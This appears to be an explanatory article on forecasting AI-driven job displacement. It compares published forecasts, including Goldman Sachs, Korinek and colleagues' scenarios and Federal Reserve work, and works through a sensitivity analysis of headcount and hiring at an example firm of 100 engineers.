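Goldman Sachs forecasts job losses by applying the past relationship between productivity and displacement to an expected productivity gain. In October, Joseph Briggs forecast that AI could displace up to 9% of workers and that slower hiring would reduce employment by a further 3%, Lichtenberg reports. In June, Briggs had described about 9% of workers, or 15 million people over a decade, as being "reallocated to new positions", which means they would still have jobs.

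A forecast based on the historical relationship between productivity and jobs combines every step between them, including prices, demand and competition, into one estimate. That's reasonable if AI resembles past technology, but the forecaster can't then say which step would have to change for the forecast to be wrong.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper of the Anthropic Institute, is the most detailed forecast to come from an AI company. It divides workers into those in cognitive jobs (management, professional, sales and office work, 62% of American employment) and everyone else. In its model, AI does some cognitive tasks itself and speeds up others, and displaced workers then look for jobs, mostly outside cognitive work. The table shows three scenarios for 2030, to which the paper assigns no probabilities.

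| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Cognitive jobs, change since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
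| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

AI did an estimated 1.4% of the economy's work in mid-2026. The middle scenario, "substantial", requires 12% by 2030, a more than eightfold rise in three and a half years. The extreme scenario requires 30%.

Most of the job losses come from tasks that AI does outright. In the substantial scenario, cognitive jobs fall by about 4.1% in a first-order version of the model because of those tasks, and by about 0.4% because people work faster on the tasks they keep. Uplift studies measure only the faster work. The result depends far more on the share of AI use that replaces the worker than on that speedup. Korinek and colleagues base this share on records of how people use Claude. About half of the use of Claude's chat app looks like delegation, as does about three-quarters of its use by other companies' software.

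The model's demand elasticity is fixed at 0.5, meaning that when AI makes a task cheaper, customers spend half of the gain on more of the same task. In the model, speeding up cognitive workers therefore always reduces their number. An elasticity this low is plausible for all office work taken together, because people can't buy much more of everything at once, but it is too low for some individual firms. Korinek and colleagues also assume competitive markets, where every saving reaches customers, and their model has no individual firms that could take business from one another. They acknowledge that it also leaves out business cycles.

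They also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers imply an outcome close to the substantial scenario. Even for work that suits AI, about 30% thought AI would save no time, while 49% thought it would at least halve the time. Readers can enter their own values in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an online version of the model. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* that Peter McCrory, who holds that post and co-wrote the model, wrote in July that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market so far.

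The US Federal Reserve has been more cautious. Its chair, Kevin Warsh, said in November that Fed staff were modelling three outcomes. EconoTimes' *Fed Outlines Three Super Intelligence Scenarios for U.S. Jobs and Growth* describes them as shared productivity gains, displaced workers, and disappointing returns after heavy investment. Federal Reserve economists found earlier in the year that AI's effects on the labour market were small and mixed, and that most firms used AI lightly or not at all (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, 2026).

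| Forecast | Factors that vary | Factors fixed or left out |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure counts | Share of time affected | Everything else |
| Acemoglu | Share of time affected, share worth automating, cost saving, labour's share of cost | Employment, prices, competition, attrition |
| Goldman Sachs | Productivity gain, state of the economy | Output, prices and demand, all folded into one historical relationship |
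| Korinek and colleagues | Use of AI, share of work affected, speedup, replacement of workers, new tasks, ease of finding a new job | Demand elasticity, price pass-through, competition between firms, recessions |

### Ten factors

*Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effect on labour, calls for forecasts that combine AI's capabilities, its spread, the redesign of work and the outcome for workers. For a single firm, that means estimating ten factors. The table lists them in the order they take effect, from a faster task to a change in headcount.

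| Factor | How to measure it | How uncertain it is |
|---|---|---|
| Share of staff using AI | Licence records in a firm, surveys elsewhere | Low for one firm. Across the US in late 2025, 18% of firms or 36% of workers, depending on the question |
| Share of time affected | Time sheets, activity logs, exposure scores | Moderate for one firm. Forecasts for the whole economy range from 20% to 60% |
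| Speedup | Uplift studies | 15–30% in most workplace trials, mostly with old tools |
| Output pass-through | Finished output at adopters and similar firms, before and after | High, from near zero to near one |
| Labour's share of cost | Company accounts | Low, a few percentage points |
| Price pass-through | Prices after a known change in costs, such as a new tax | High, with almost no data for AI |
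| Demand elasticity | Sales after a price change that demand did not cause | Very high, from 0.02 to 6.77 in Bessen's three industries |
| Competitors' response | Adoption by firms selling in the same market | Very high, with no estimates for AI |
| Attrition | Payroll records | Low, though fewer people quit in a recession |
| Speed of reorganisation | Repeated surveys of job design | Very high, from months to decades |

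Output pass-through, the share of extra output that reaches finished work, is easy to count twice. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, it was a little under a third for code, mostly because coding is only part of an engineer's job. At the example firm, averaging a 25% coding gain over the whole job already reduces it to 8.7%, which is also about a third. A forecaster who then takes a third of the 8.7% subtracts the same loss twice.

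After averaging, output pass-through should cover only further losses, such as time that workers keep for themselves or work that waits for a colleague. The Korean survey suggests that these losses can erase nearly all of the gain, while Chen and Stratton's ratio suggests that they erase very little. Agrawal and colleagues add that productivity is especially sensitive to tasks that few people can do, so a forecaster should find out how many people can do the slow step.

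A forecaster should deduct the time spent checking AI's work only from savings that workers estimated themselves. Workday, which sells software for managing staff, found that reviewing and correcting AI output takes up 37–40% of the time that AI appears to save, Hazan reports. Workers may have left this time out of their estimates, but trials that time a task from start to finish already include it.

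Attrition is well measured, but published rates measure different things. Korinek and colleagues use 11% a year for the whole economy and roughly 7.5% for cognitive jobs. Their rates are based on people who become unemployed, so they exclude people who move directly to another employer, whom a firm also has to replace. The large firms in Raymond and Dillon's data lost about 1.8% of their staff a month, or roughly 20% a year.

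### The 100 engineers again

A fuller forecast for the firm with 100 engineers starts from the same figures. Coding takes 40% of the engineers' time and AI lets them write 25% more code per hour, so an engineer who uses it needs 8% fewer hours per unit of output. The earlier forecast of 92 engineers assumed that everyone used AI, that all the time saved went into output and that sales stayed flat.

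1. If 60% of the engineers use AI, hours per unit fall by 4.8% across the firm.
2. That could raise output per hour by 5.0% (1 ÷ 0.952).
3. If half of the gain reaches finished output, productivity rises by 2.5%.
4. If engineers' pay is 60% of the firm's costs, the cost of a unit falls by 1.5%.
5. If the firm passes on 80% of the saving, its price falls by 1.2%.
6. Sales then rise by 0.6% if the demand elasticity ε is 0.5, or by 3.6% if it is 3.
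7. Subtracting the 2.5% rise in productivity from the rise in sales gives a 1.9% fall in headcount in the first case and a 1.1% rise in the second.

The firm needs 98 or 101 engineers. Steps 4 to 7 apply the formula (εsφ − 1) to a gain of 2.5% instead of 1%.

The two results could describe the same firm before and after its competitors adopt AI. The elasticity of demand for its product may be 3 while it alone cuts its price, and 0.5 once every firm has done so. The firm would then fall from 101 engineers to 98 with no change in its own use of AI.

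A firm that doesn't adopt AI loses sales when its competitors adopt it and cut their prices. If a 1.2% price cut by this firm alone raises its sales by 3.6%, and the same cut by every firm raises them by 0.6%, then a cut by every firm except this one lowers its sales by about 3%. The firm would then need 97 engineers instead of 100, even though an uplift study of its staff would have no AI use to measure.

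### The factors that matter most

The table changes one factor at a time and holds the others at the values above.

| Factor and range | Headcount if ε = 0.5 | Headcount if ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Values above | −1.9% | +1.1% |
| Staff using AI, 30% to 90% | −0.9% to −2.9% | +0.5% to +1.7% |
| Time affected, 20% to 60% | −0.9% to −2.9% | +0.5% to +1.7% |
| Speedup, 15% to 60% | −1.2% to −3.8% | +0.7% to +2.2% |
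| Output pass-through, 0.1 to 1 | −0.4% to −3.8% | +0.2% to +2.2% |
| Labour's share of cost, 40% to 80% | −2.1% to −1.7% | −0.1% to +2.3% |
| Price pass-through, 0.4 to 1 | −2.2% to −1.8% | −0.7% to +2.0% |

Demand elasticity matters most because it determines whether the firm adds or cuts jobs. A larger speedup cuts more jobs when elasticity is below about 2.1 and adds more when it is above. Output pass-through has the largest effect on the size of the change. Price pass-through matters little when elasticity is low but can turn job growth into decline when elasticity is high.

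The size of the speedup can double the change in employment but never reverses its direction. An economist who can fund only one more study would therefore learn more about jobs from the prices and sales of firms that have adopted AI than from another productivity trial with their employees.

In the simulation in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, far fewer people lost work at a demand elasticity of 4 than at 1.5. Doubling the elasticity from 4 to 8 cut the rise in unemployment only from 0.7 percentage points to 0.3, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Forecasters therefore need a precise figure when the elasticity is between about 1 and 4, where estimates are scarce, but not when demand is very elastic.

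### Why hiring moves first

Suppose 15 of the 100 engineers leave each year. The firm must hire 15 people to stay at 100, but only 13.1 to end the year at 98.1. Choosing the lower headcount therefore cuts hiring by 13% but headcount by 1.9%. The percentage fall in hiring equals the percentage fall in headcount divided by the yearly attrition rate, so at a firm that loses 20% of its staff a year, the same cut in headcount would reduce hiring by 9.5%.

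A 1.9% change in headcount would be hard for economists to detect, and is too small to rule out even with Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish records. Hiring is easier to study, but only across many firms. One firm that usually hires 15 people could hire 13 or 17 by chance. Across a hundred such firms, the same change in headcount would reduce total hiring from 1,500 people to about 1,310, a drop several times larger than chance alone would normally produce.

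The fall in hiring is temporary, however. Once the firm has 98 engineers, it needs to replace almost 15 leavers a year again. A forecaster who expected the 13% fall to continue would predict far too many job losses. If the firm adjusts over three years, hiring is only about 4% lower in each of those years, which is harder to detect. The speed of reorganisation therefore hardly changes the firm's final headcount, but it determines how far hiring falls in the meantime.

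### When the method fails

The calculation assumes that people still do part of the work, so extra sales create extra work for them. If AI does 90% of a job, sales have to grow tenfold to keep everyone employed, and if AI does all of it, no growth in sales is enough.

A price elasticity of demand estimated from small price changes applies only to small price changes, because customers eventually have enough. Suppose labour is a firm's only cost, the price falls by 90%, and a forecaster keeps using an elasticity of 3. The forecaster would predict that sales rise a thousandfold and that the firm needs a hundred times as many people, but customers are unlikely to buy that much more.

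If AI does a task for 5% less than a worker costs, the firm has almost no saving to pass on to customers, but it no longer needs the worker for that task. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this "so-so automation". Korinek and colleagues account for it by separating tasks that AI does from tasks that it speeds up. A forecast of a firm's employment should make the same distinction and include the hours of work that AI agents finish with no human involvement.

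The method also fails when AI removes the need for a service, as mobile banking removed the need for many branch visits. Suppose calls to a support centre fall by 10% because customers ask a chatbot instead. At the same productivity, the centre needs 10% fewer agents, about five times the loss at the example firm. A support manager would spot the drop early by tracking calls per customer, which most companies already record.
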